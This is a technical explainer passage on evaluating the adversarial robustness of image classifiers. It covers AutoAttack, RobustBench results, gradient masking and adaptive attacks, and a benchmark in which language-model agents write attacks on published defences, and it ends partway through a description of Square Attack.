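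2. Auto-PGD runs again with a targeted version of DLR, a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. It takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack that follows the gradients of the logits, takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes and reads only the model's scores.

The ensemble uses the targeted version of FAB because the untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much computation with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

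The table shows how differently the four attacks can perform on the same model. It covers the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and four CIFAR-10 defences published in 2019 and 2020 by teams led by Pang, Chan, Wang and Xiao. The figures are percentage accuracies, with each attack run on the whole test set.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
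|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Wang | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

On Pang's model, the cross-entropy attack finds almost no errors, while the two attacks based on differences between logits find an error for every image. FAB is the strongest single attack on Wang's model, but the other attacks still find errors that it misses. The outputs of Xiao's model change abruptly, which makes its gradients unreliable for finding errors. FAB finds no errors on this model, and Square Attack does best because it uses no gradients. Square Attack also produced the lowest or joint lowest accuracy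 on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested.

Auto-PGD with DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks, never falling more than 12 points behind the best. The others fell behind by as much as 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. But the cross-entropy version did best on average against models with random components. It keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class after the predicted label has changed, so the error is more likely to persist on the next random draw.

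AutoAttack needs the most computation on robust models, because fewer images drop out early. Scionis and colleagues counted forward and backward passes through the network and found that AutoAttack used an average of 192 per image on a model with no robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%. An image that withstands all four attacks must therefore take nearly 10,000 passes, about half of them for Square Attack.

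Croce and colleagues took 11.8 hours to test one CIFAR-10 network on a single graphics processor. Repeating the test with four random seeds gave an average robust accuracy of 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points. The result is therefore easy to reproduce, but all four runs may have missed the same errors.

### The re-test of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recently published or submitted papers on defences. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The largest drop was for an MNIST model, from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original figure, which was obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD attack.

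The re-test also changed which ideas looked promising. Zhang and Xu had reported 68.7% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model, far above the 47.04% Mądry and colleagues had reported for theirs. Under AutoAttack, the figures fell to 36.45% and 44.04% respectively, so the newer model was less robust than the older one.

Small drops are weaker evidence that the original test was poor, because some papers had used only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models themselves. These differences are unlikely to explain drops of 30 points. Most papers had relied on PGD or a weaker attack, and the table above shows how badly a single attack can fail.

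Croce and Hein ran nine further tests on models with random components. They averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, whose perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. Robust accuracy fell in every test, and by more than 10 points in seven of them.

### Reading the RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to models that other researchers submit and publishes the results. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 list for $l_\infty$ at 8/255 had 98 robust models. The table shows the best entry from each year with a new record. In the network names, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

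| Year | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Network | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | WideResNet-34-10 | none |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | WideResNet-28-10 | photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
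| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

The 2018 entry is a model by Mądry and colleagues, and the 2024 entry is one by Bartoldson and colleagues. Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first two years and by only 8 in the next four. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, also counted 98 robust models in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024.

The records mix the effects of larger networks, more data and better training methods. Three entries from 2021 used the same method and the same 100 million synthetic images, so comparing them isolates the effect of network size. Robust accuracy was 58.50% for a small ResNet-18, 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16.

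The RobustBench leaderboard has one column for AutoAttack's result and another for "best known robust accuracy", which is the lowest accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found. "Best" here means the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench ranks models by this second column. MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score on the list, 75.28%, but ranks second because an attack adapted to it reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

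The two columns differ for 16 of the 98 models, by at most 0.13 points for eleven of them and by 0.37 to 11.1 points for the other five. Where the columns agree, AutoAttack may have come close to the true figure, or perhaps nobody has tried a stronger attack.

A fixed test is reliable only for some kinds of model, so Croce and colleagues restrict which models they accept. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Square Attack uses much less information about the model than those attacks do, so its success suggests that the gradients were misleading. The warning misses some cases, and RobustBench invites model-specific attacks as a complement to AutoAttack.

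On CIFAR-100, also at 8/255, the top RobustBench entry has a robust accuracy of 42.67% under AutoAttack and 42.66% when results from other attacks are included. The difference is a single test image, for which the MALT attack found an adversarial example.

On ImageNet, at the smaller radius of 4/255, the highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's data is 62.12%, again for a MeanSparse model. Adapted attacks lowered the scores of the MeanSparse models on CIFAR by two to three points, so 62.12% may be somewhat too high.

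### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate an ordinary network would be on the same task. Bunzel worked this out for 186 RobustBench models. The last column of the table covers only models for which Bunzel found a published result for exactly the same network design. The number of such models is in brackets.

| Test | Robust models | Average ordinary accuracy | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below the same design |
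|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $l_\infty$ | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, $l_2$ | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, $l_\infty$ | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, $l_\infty$ | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 (30) |

The last column is the better estimate of how much ordinary accuracy is lost through robust training, because the best ordinary models also differ in design. These figures are still averages over old and new models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% ordinary accuracy, about six points below the best ordinary model.

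Comparing a single pair of models can understate the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness. The best robust network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network in the last row. But the robust network is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional images, which would probably have helped the ordinary network too. Bunzel's comparison has a similar problem for about half of the models, which have no exact match. WideResNet-70-16, for example, is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which probably understates the loss.

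Combining two networks can also recover some accuracy. MixedNUTS, which mixes an ordinary classifier with a robust one, has 95.19% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a best known robust accuracy of 69.71%.

### An ensemble of minimum-norm attacks

AutoAttack tests one radius at a time and does not show how much a larger effort would find. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues instead built ensembles from minimum-norm attacks, so one run gives the whole robustness curve.

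The seven attacks in the pool are DDN, FMN, ALMA, σ-zero, PDPGD, PDGD (a simpler relative of PDPGD), and a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its radius during the run, much as FMN does. Each attack can run for up to 1,000 queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass. The pool also includes runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, for most attacks, five random restarts.

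Scionis and colleagues ask how closely a much cheaper selection can approach the results of the whole pool, as measured by the optimality index from AttackBench. A greedy procedure divides up the queries:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For every attack, consider raising its allowance to each higher multiple of 100.
3. Divide the resulting gain in the average index by the number of extra queries.
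4. Make the change with the highest gain per query, and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing helps.

Suppose 200 queries for one attack would raise the index by 4 points, and 1,000 queries for another would raise it by 10. The first adds 0.02 points per query and the second 0.01, so the procedure picks the first. It then recalculates every gain, because an attack adds less to the index once another has found the same perturbations.

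Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can run the smallest first and continue later. The largest ensembles divide their queries as follows.

| Norm | Division of 12,000 queries |
|---|---|
| $l_0$ | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
| $l_1$ | Auto-PGD 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
| $l_2$ | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, Auto-PGD 2,900 |
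| $l_\infty$ | Auto-PGD 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

DDN receives no queries, although it was the best single $l_2$ attack in AttackBench. As with attack C in the first example, whether an attack is included depends on what it adds to the others. For $l_1$ and $l_\infty$, more than 70% of the queries go to random restarts.

### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues used the procedure to choose ensembles on 17 models, then tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. To get a curve from AutoAttack, they ran it at ten radii per model and joined the points with straight lines. The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query ensembles, and its last two columns count the held-out models on which the ensemble did at least as well.

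| Norm | Average index, AutoAttack | Average index, ensemble | Whole curve | Customary radius only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l_1$ | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| $l_2$ | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| $l_\infty$ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The clearest improvement is in $l_2$. At the usual radius, the ensemble lowered measured robust accuracy by 1.5 points on average, and from 20.3% to 15.5% on one ImageNet model. With only 4,000 queries, the $l_2$ ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at that radius, but the $l_1$ ensemble did so on only two.

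AutoAttack is slightly stronger on the standard $l_\infty$ test. Robust accuracy was on average 0.2 points higher under the ensemble than under AutoAttack, even though the ensemble used more queries on every model. The ensemble's advantage over the whole curve may also be a little exaggerated. Where a robustness curve flattens out, a straight line between two of its points runs above it, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

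Seven of the 13 held-out models came from papers that had also supplied a model for choosing the ensembles, so the held-out set was not fully independent. More seriously, every attack in the pool relies on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool cannot fairly test a defence that makes gradients misleading. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack for such cases.

### Rankings that change with the radius

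Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack's results at each radius. For $l_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models changed rank by at least five places as the radius changed. For $l_\infty$ attacks on ImageNet, all ten models changed rank by at least two places.

Many of these changes in ranking may matter little in practice. At very small radii, the ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy. Above the customary radius, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models in $l_\infty$ that changed places. But in their $l_2$ example, one CIFAR-10 model leads another by 71.1% to 58.9% at a radius of 0.5 and falls behind it at larger radii.

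One way to rank models without choosing a radius is to divide the area under each model's robustness curve by the area under an ideal curve. For each image, the ideal curve uses the largest distance that any model in the comparison achieved. A score of 100% means that no other model was more robust on any image.

The rankings differ greatly between norms. The CIFAR-10 model that came first in $l_\infty$ was 13th in $l_0$, 14th in $l_1$ and 16th in $l_2$. A model trained for $l_1$ robustness was among the top three in $l_0$, $l_1$ and $l_2$ but 16th in $l_\infty$.

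The area score still depends on a choice of radii, because it weights every radius equally until the ideal curve reaches zero. That range can include radii at which some images no longer fit their original labels.

### Running and reporting a test

A sound evaluation of a new model could go like this:

1. Choose the norm and radius before running any attack, and check that changes of that size leave the true label intact.
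2. Measure ordinary accuracy on the images that the attacks will use.
3. Run AutoAttack, and keep the worst result for each image.
4. Recheck every successful perturbation by measuring its norm, its pixel range and the model's answer.
5. Investigate any warning, especially an attack without gradients that beats the attacks with gradients.
6. Write an attack for the particular defence if it has random, abrupt or otherwise unusual parts.
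7. Run a minimum-norm attack or repeat the test at other radii, and add other norms if the claim extends to them.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of the sixth step. Its defence makes a discrete choice partway through the computation, so a tiny change to the image can abruptly change the result. Wang expected an ordinary test to overstate the defence's robustness, so Wang also attacked several smoother substitute models and tried the resulting images on the defence.

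The report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and compare the result:

- The norm, the exact radius, the pixel scale and the image size. Several RobustBench entries use 0.031, which is slightly less than 8/255.
- The number of test images and how the tester chose them.
- Every attack's version, loss, steps, restarts and queries, with its separate result as well as the combined one.
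- The network design and any extra training data, together with the ordinary accuracy of the same design after normal training.
- The model's weights, the code and the software versions. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of the same software changed ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points.

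## When attacks fail on a model that is not robust

Some models withstand gradient attacks only because their gradients are zero, random or misleading. The norm ball around the input still contains misclassified points, but the attack does not find them. Researchers call this gradient masking. One example is Xiao's model in the AutoAttack comparison. Square Attack did best on that model because it uses no gradients.

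Masking can arise by accident during training, as in catastrophic overfitting. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three causes in defences whose design makes masking unavoidable: steps with no useful derivative, randomness, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. An attacker who knows the defence can usually work around all three.

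### Steps without a useful derivative

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Raising a value from 0.34 to 0.341 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. But raising it to 0.36 changes the rounded value from 0.3 to 0.4, so the attacker can still change the model's prediction.

The usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the model unchanged, but replaces the awkward step with a smooth one when computing the gradient. Backpropagation through layers $f_1, \dots, f_n$ multiplies their Jacobians $J_1, \dots, J_n$, the matrices that describe how each layer's outputs change with its inputs. If layer $i$ has no useful Jacobian, the attacker picks a smooth function $h \approx f_i$ and uses its Jacobian $J_h$ instead:

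$$\nabla_x L \approx J_1^\top \cdots J_{i-1}^\top\; J_h^\top\; J_{i+1}^\top \cdots J_n^\top\, \nabla_z L .$$

A preprocessing step $g$ that barely changes the image, such as rounding or JPEG compression, can be treated as if it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) \approx \nabla_u L\big(f(u),\,y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the gradient at 0.3 and applies it to the original 0.34. This gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. Athalye and colleagues found that the real layer has to stay in the forward pass, because the attack became many times weaker or failed completely when they used the stand-in for both passes.

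Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defence's designers had reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, and accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. Adversarial training alone gave 47%, so adding the encoding reduced robust accuracy. The encoded model had been trained against a weak attack and had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

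### Randomness

A defence may also change the image or the network at random each time it classifies. The gradient then differs from one run to the next, and a perturbation that works once may fail on the next try. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, follows the average gradient over the randomness $r$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),\,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x),\,y)\big] \approx \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),\,y).$$

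Suppose one coordinate's gradient averages 0.1 but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a bell curve, a single run gives the right sign 54% of the time, the average of 100 runs 84% of the time, and the average of 1,000 runs 99.9% of the time.

One ImageNet defence enlarged each picture by a random amount and placed it at random inside a slightly larger frame. The strongest attack its designers tried left accuracy at 32.8%, and they called an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible". Using expectation over transformation (EOT), Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero at a radius of 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

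An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the randomness during the search rather than afterwards. Mixup Inference, a defence that blends each input with random other images, kept about 57% accuracy when its designers attacked it by averaging several finished perturbations. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) instead computed the gradient through the whole set of blends at every step. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

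A model with randomized outputs may eventually misclassify even an unmodified image. Tramèr and colleagues found one that did so 5–10% of the time.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences clean up the image before classifying it by running a network many times in a loop. Backpropagating through the loop is like training an extremely deep network, so the gradient may vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues propose searching only among images that the clean-up step $g$ leaves unchanged. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(u)$, where $h$ is differentiable and $g(h(u)) = h(u)$ for every $u$. The attacker can then follow the gradient of $f(h(u))$, where $f$ is the classifier, without backpropagating through the loop.

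BPDA can work here too. PixelDefend used an image generator to move each CIFAR-10 picture towards a more probable one. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack and argued that attacking the whole system would take too much computation and fail for numerical reasons. Athalye and colleagues treated the clean-up step as the identity function in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%.

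If the flatness comes from the loss function, the attacker can change the loss. Very confident models have this problem with cross-entropy, as described earlier. Tramèr and colleagues met a harder case in a network that compares an image's internal features $\phi(x)$ with a fixed centre $\mu_i$ for each class and picks the closest. Its largest logit was near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then minimised the distance to each wrong class's centre directly,

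$$\|\phi(x+\delta) - \mu_i\|_2^2,$$

and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack targets a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

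After that, designers began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no defence papers did so in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Yet they overcame all 13 defences they tested, which came from ICLR and two other leading conferences. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they did not drop any defence that proved difficult.

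The designers had often reused an adaptive attack written for a different defence, and some had stopped their attacks too early. One defence trained several networks to disagree with each other, and its designers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01. Their attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the radius, barely enough to reach the edge of the ball. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time.

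| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| A few repeats of that attack | 0% |

This defence did not mask gradients at all, and ordinary attacks with better settings were enough.

Defences that reject suspicious inputs call for a different objective, because the attacker has to fool the classifier without alerting the detector. One detector adds noise to the input and checks whether the logits change in an unusual way. PGD gives itself away by making the model abnormally confident in the wrong class. Minimum-norm attacks end so close to the boundary that a little noise changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image $x_t$ of another class and made the attacked image imitate its logits, by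 minimising

$$\|z(x+\delta) - z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

They averaged this loss over the noise. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught none of the attacks, although its designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. Their attacks were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences, since they started with plain gradient descent on the whole defence and added complications only when that failed.

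### Warning signs

A tester can often spot masking without understanding the defence. Most of the following checks come from Athalye and colleagues.

| Sign | Test | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| A query or transfer attack beats the white-box attack | Run Square Attack, and try images made for a similar model | The white-box attacker knows more |
| One step beats many | Compare FGSM with a long PGD run at the same radius | PGD should do at least as well |
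| Random guessing finds errors | Try 100,000 random points in balls where PGD failed | Random search is normally far weaker |
| Accuracy stays high at an enormous radius | Raise the radius until any image is allowed | The ball then contains images of every class |
| Accuracy hardly falls as the radius grows | Plot the robustness curve | A larger ball contains all the errors of a smaller one |

These signs can have other causes. FGSM can also beat PGD because PGD's steps are too short, as an earlier example showed. But in every case the attack has missed errors, so the reported robust accuracy is too high.

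The check at an enormous radius is especially clear for $l_\infty$. At a radius of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey square. The model must give that square a single answer, so with ten equally common classes its true worst-case accuracy is at most 10%. The paper proposing one defence, an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, reported nearly 40% at that radius and cited the falling curve as evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues took the 40% as proof of masking. The implementation applied a logarithm to numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients unstable. Removing the unstable steps, changing the loss and repeating the attack lowered accuracy at a radius of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

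Adding steps is harder to interpret. If accuracy keeps falling, the original attack was too short. If accuracy stays the same, the attack may have converged or the gradient may be useless, and a plot of the loss can help distinguish the two. On a model with masked gradients, Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 and found that the loss swung up and down without steady progress, and that the few errors the attack found seemed to be due to luck.

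A large gap between two white-box attacks is another reason to look closer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a module to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that weakens some of its internal signals. The module raises accuracy from 47.51% to 57.01% under 100 steps of PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. Two thirds of the apparent gain disappears under the stronger test. The module may still help a little, but an attack written for it could reduce the remaining three-point gain.

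### Automatic checks

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such signs into six measurements that a program can take:

- **Unavailable gradients:** the gradient is zero or the computation fails.
- **Unstable predictions:** the loss changes by 10% or more on average over 100 random points within an $l_2$ distance of 0.001.
- **Silent success:** the attack passed through an error but returned a later point that the model classifies correctly.
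- **Incomplete optimisation:** the last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss.
- **Transfer failure:** the attack fools the simplified model it used for the search but not the real one.
- **Unconstrained failure:** the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

Each kind of failure points to a remedy, such as BPDA, EOT, more steps or a new loss. The tester checks gradients and predictions on about ten images before starting the full attack, since a fault in either would make it pointless to run. Silent success, a programming error, affected the standard PGD code in four widely used attack libraries.

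Pintor and colleagues tried the procedure on seven defences, with 100 test images for each. The table gives each defence's robust accuracy under the original test, under two versions of Auto-PGD, and after they fixed the faults.

| Defence | Original test | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
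| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial example detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

DLR does badly on the last defence because that model gives unfamiliar inputs almost equal scores for every class, which makes the denominator of the DLR loss close to zero.

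The indicators flagged no problems on an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. But Pintor and colleagues already knew that most of the seven original tests were wrong, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the indicators can find undiscovered faults. They also applied the indicators to models from six newer papers and called all six evaluations unreliable, because unconstrained attacks failed on at least two of ten images. RobustBench lists models from five of those papers, and no later attack listed there has lowered the accuracy measured by AutoAttack by even 0.1 points for any of them. An unconstrained attack can get stuck in a flat region far outside the ball, but that region need not affect a search inside the ball.

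Auto-ART, Talluri's testing framework, checks for gradient masking before it runs any computationally intensive attacks. It flags a model if at least two of these three signals exceed a threshold: the average length of the loss gradient, the gap between white-box and query attacks, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. Talluri reports that the check catches 11 of 12 known cases (92%), but he chose the gradient threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 cases.

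The gradient signal is also questionable because it flags long gradients, so the zero gradients that defensive distillation produces would pass. In a test on ten RobustBench models, the signal exceeded its threshold for two, whose robust accuracies are 60.27% and 43.21%. The leaderboard lists no attack that beats AutoAttack on either model. For now, a low score from this check is not a good reason to skip the stronger tests.

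### Three gaps on the leaderboard

RobustBench records the attack that produced each "best known" figure, so it shows how AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of some models. One of these is Xiao's model from the earlier comparison, a k-winners-take-all network in which each layer keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is accurate only very close to the image. AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy. One run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered it to 7.40%.

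Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over $M = 20{,}000$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x L(x+\nu_j,\,y) + \nabla_x L(x-\nu_j,\,y)\Big],$$

where each coordinate of the noise $\nu_j$ has a standard deviation of 8/255. Over 100 steps, this takes two million gradients per image. The formula resembles EOT, but here the attacker supplies the randomness, since the model itself has none. They attacked a different network with the same defence, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and its accuracy fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training would probably have worked better without the defence.

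MeanSparse modifies a network after training. Roughly, it sets internal values that are close to their average to exactly that average, so the gradient through them is zero. The adapted attack mentioned earlier, Auto-PGD with BPDA, lowered the modified network's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the original network, which is the leaderboard's top entry. A second MeanSparse model fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of the network it modifies. On this evidence, MeanSparse adds no robustness to either network.

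A transfer attack exposed the third gap. A team added a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an existing robust network. The full model had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Testers then ran Auto-PGD on the network without the block and tried the resulting images on the full model. Its accuracy fell to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks, but here the substitute was almost the same model with better gradients.

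RobustBench marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for the k-winners-take-all and neural ODE models, but not for MeanSparse. The mark, like AutoAttack's own warning, depends on Square Attack, so a model whose gradients are only partly blocked can go unmarked.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. Some defences add noise to each input and then use a diffusion model to remove it, which is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation as well. This combines two causes of masking, because the denoising is random and applies a large network many times.

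Talluri summarises two re-tests. In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion process and had tried each attacked image only once. When they corrected both faults, the reported robustness fell sharply. The group that built the DiffHammer testing framework independently reached the same conclusion.

Testing a randomised defence only once per image can greatly understate its vulnerability. If the defence misclassifies an attacked image in 20% of runs, it will usually pass a single test. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The defender can take a majority vote over many runs, which would nearly always give the right answer in this example. However, Kassis and colleagues also broke defences that used majority votes, so their perturbations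 must have made the model wrong in most runs.

### Attacks written by language models

Breaking a published defence takes expert time, so researchers have begun to test whether language models can do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a language-model agent a paper describing a defence, along with the defence's code. The agent must write a program that generates adversarial images. The result is easy to check by testing whether the defended model misclassifies them.

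To find real defences, they began with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after several hours of effort, often because it relied on outdated software. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a Google self-study course that rewrote published ideas as simply as possible.

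In the 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course examples but only 37% of the real defences. Results on the course examples predicted results on the real defences poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 75% and 79% of the course examples, but 13% and 30% of the real defences. The best single agent in the March 2025 preprint broke 21% of the real defences. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

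Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. They also warn that a successful attack is not conclusive evidence against a defence, since they may have run some defences in simplified form or with poor settings.

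## Attacking with queries alone

An attacker who can only submit inputs and read outputs can still estimate a gradient. The simplest way is to nudge one coordinate at a time and see how the loss changes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+h e_i,\,y)-L(x-h e_i,\,y)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is small. One gradient takes $2d$ queries, which is 6,144 on CIFAR-10 and 301,056 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019). At that rate, a single ImageNet gradient would have taken nearly three hours, and PGD needs dozens of them.

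Practical query attacks are much cheaper because they make do with a rough gradient or none at all.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the model returns its class scores, the attacker can compute the loss at any point and measure its slope along random directions instead of single coordinates. Ilyas and colleagues used such an estimate in 2018 under the name NES, short for natural evolution strategies:

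$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i,\,y)-L(x-\sigma u_i,\,y)\big]\,u_i .$$

Each $u_i$ is a random vector with independent normal entries, and $\sigma$ is a small distance. The difference in brackets weights each direction by how steeply the loss rises along it. Averaging over many directions cancels the parts unrelated to the gradient. The attacker then uses $\hat g$ in PGD in place of the true gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes such estimators as still widely used.

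With $n=50$, or 100 queries, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 if the loss is nearly linear, so an $l_2$ step along the estimate raises the loss about 13% as much as a step along the true gradient. But it takes a sixty-first of the queries, so the loss rises nearly eight times as much per query. The cosine grows only with the square root of $n$, which favours many rough steps over a few accurate ones.

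On a 224-pixel ImageNet image, the same 100 queries give a cosine of about 0.02. Some attacks therefore search a smaller space. If the attacker divides the image into a 28-by-28 grid of tiles and changes all the pixels in a tile equally, the number of coordinates falls from 150,528 to 2,352.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, replaced the gradient with a random search. They had noticed that successful $l_\infty$ perturbations usually move almost every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$, so their attack tries only those extreme values:

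1. Divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide, and shift each colour of each stripe by $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position.
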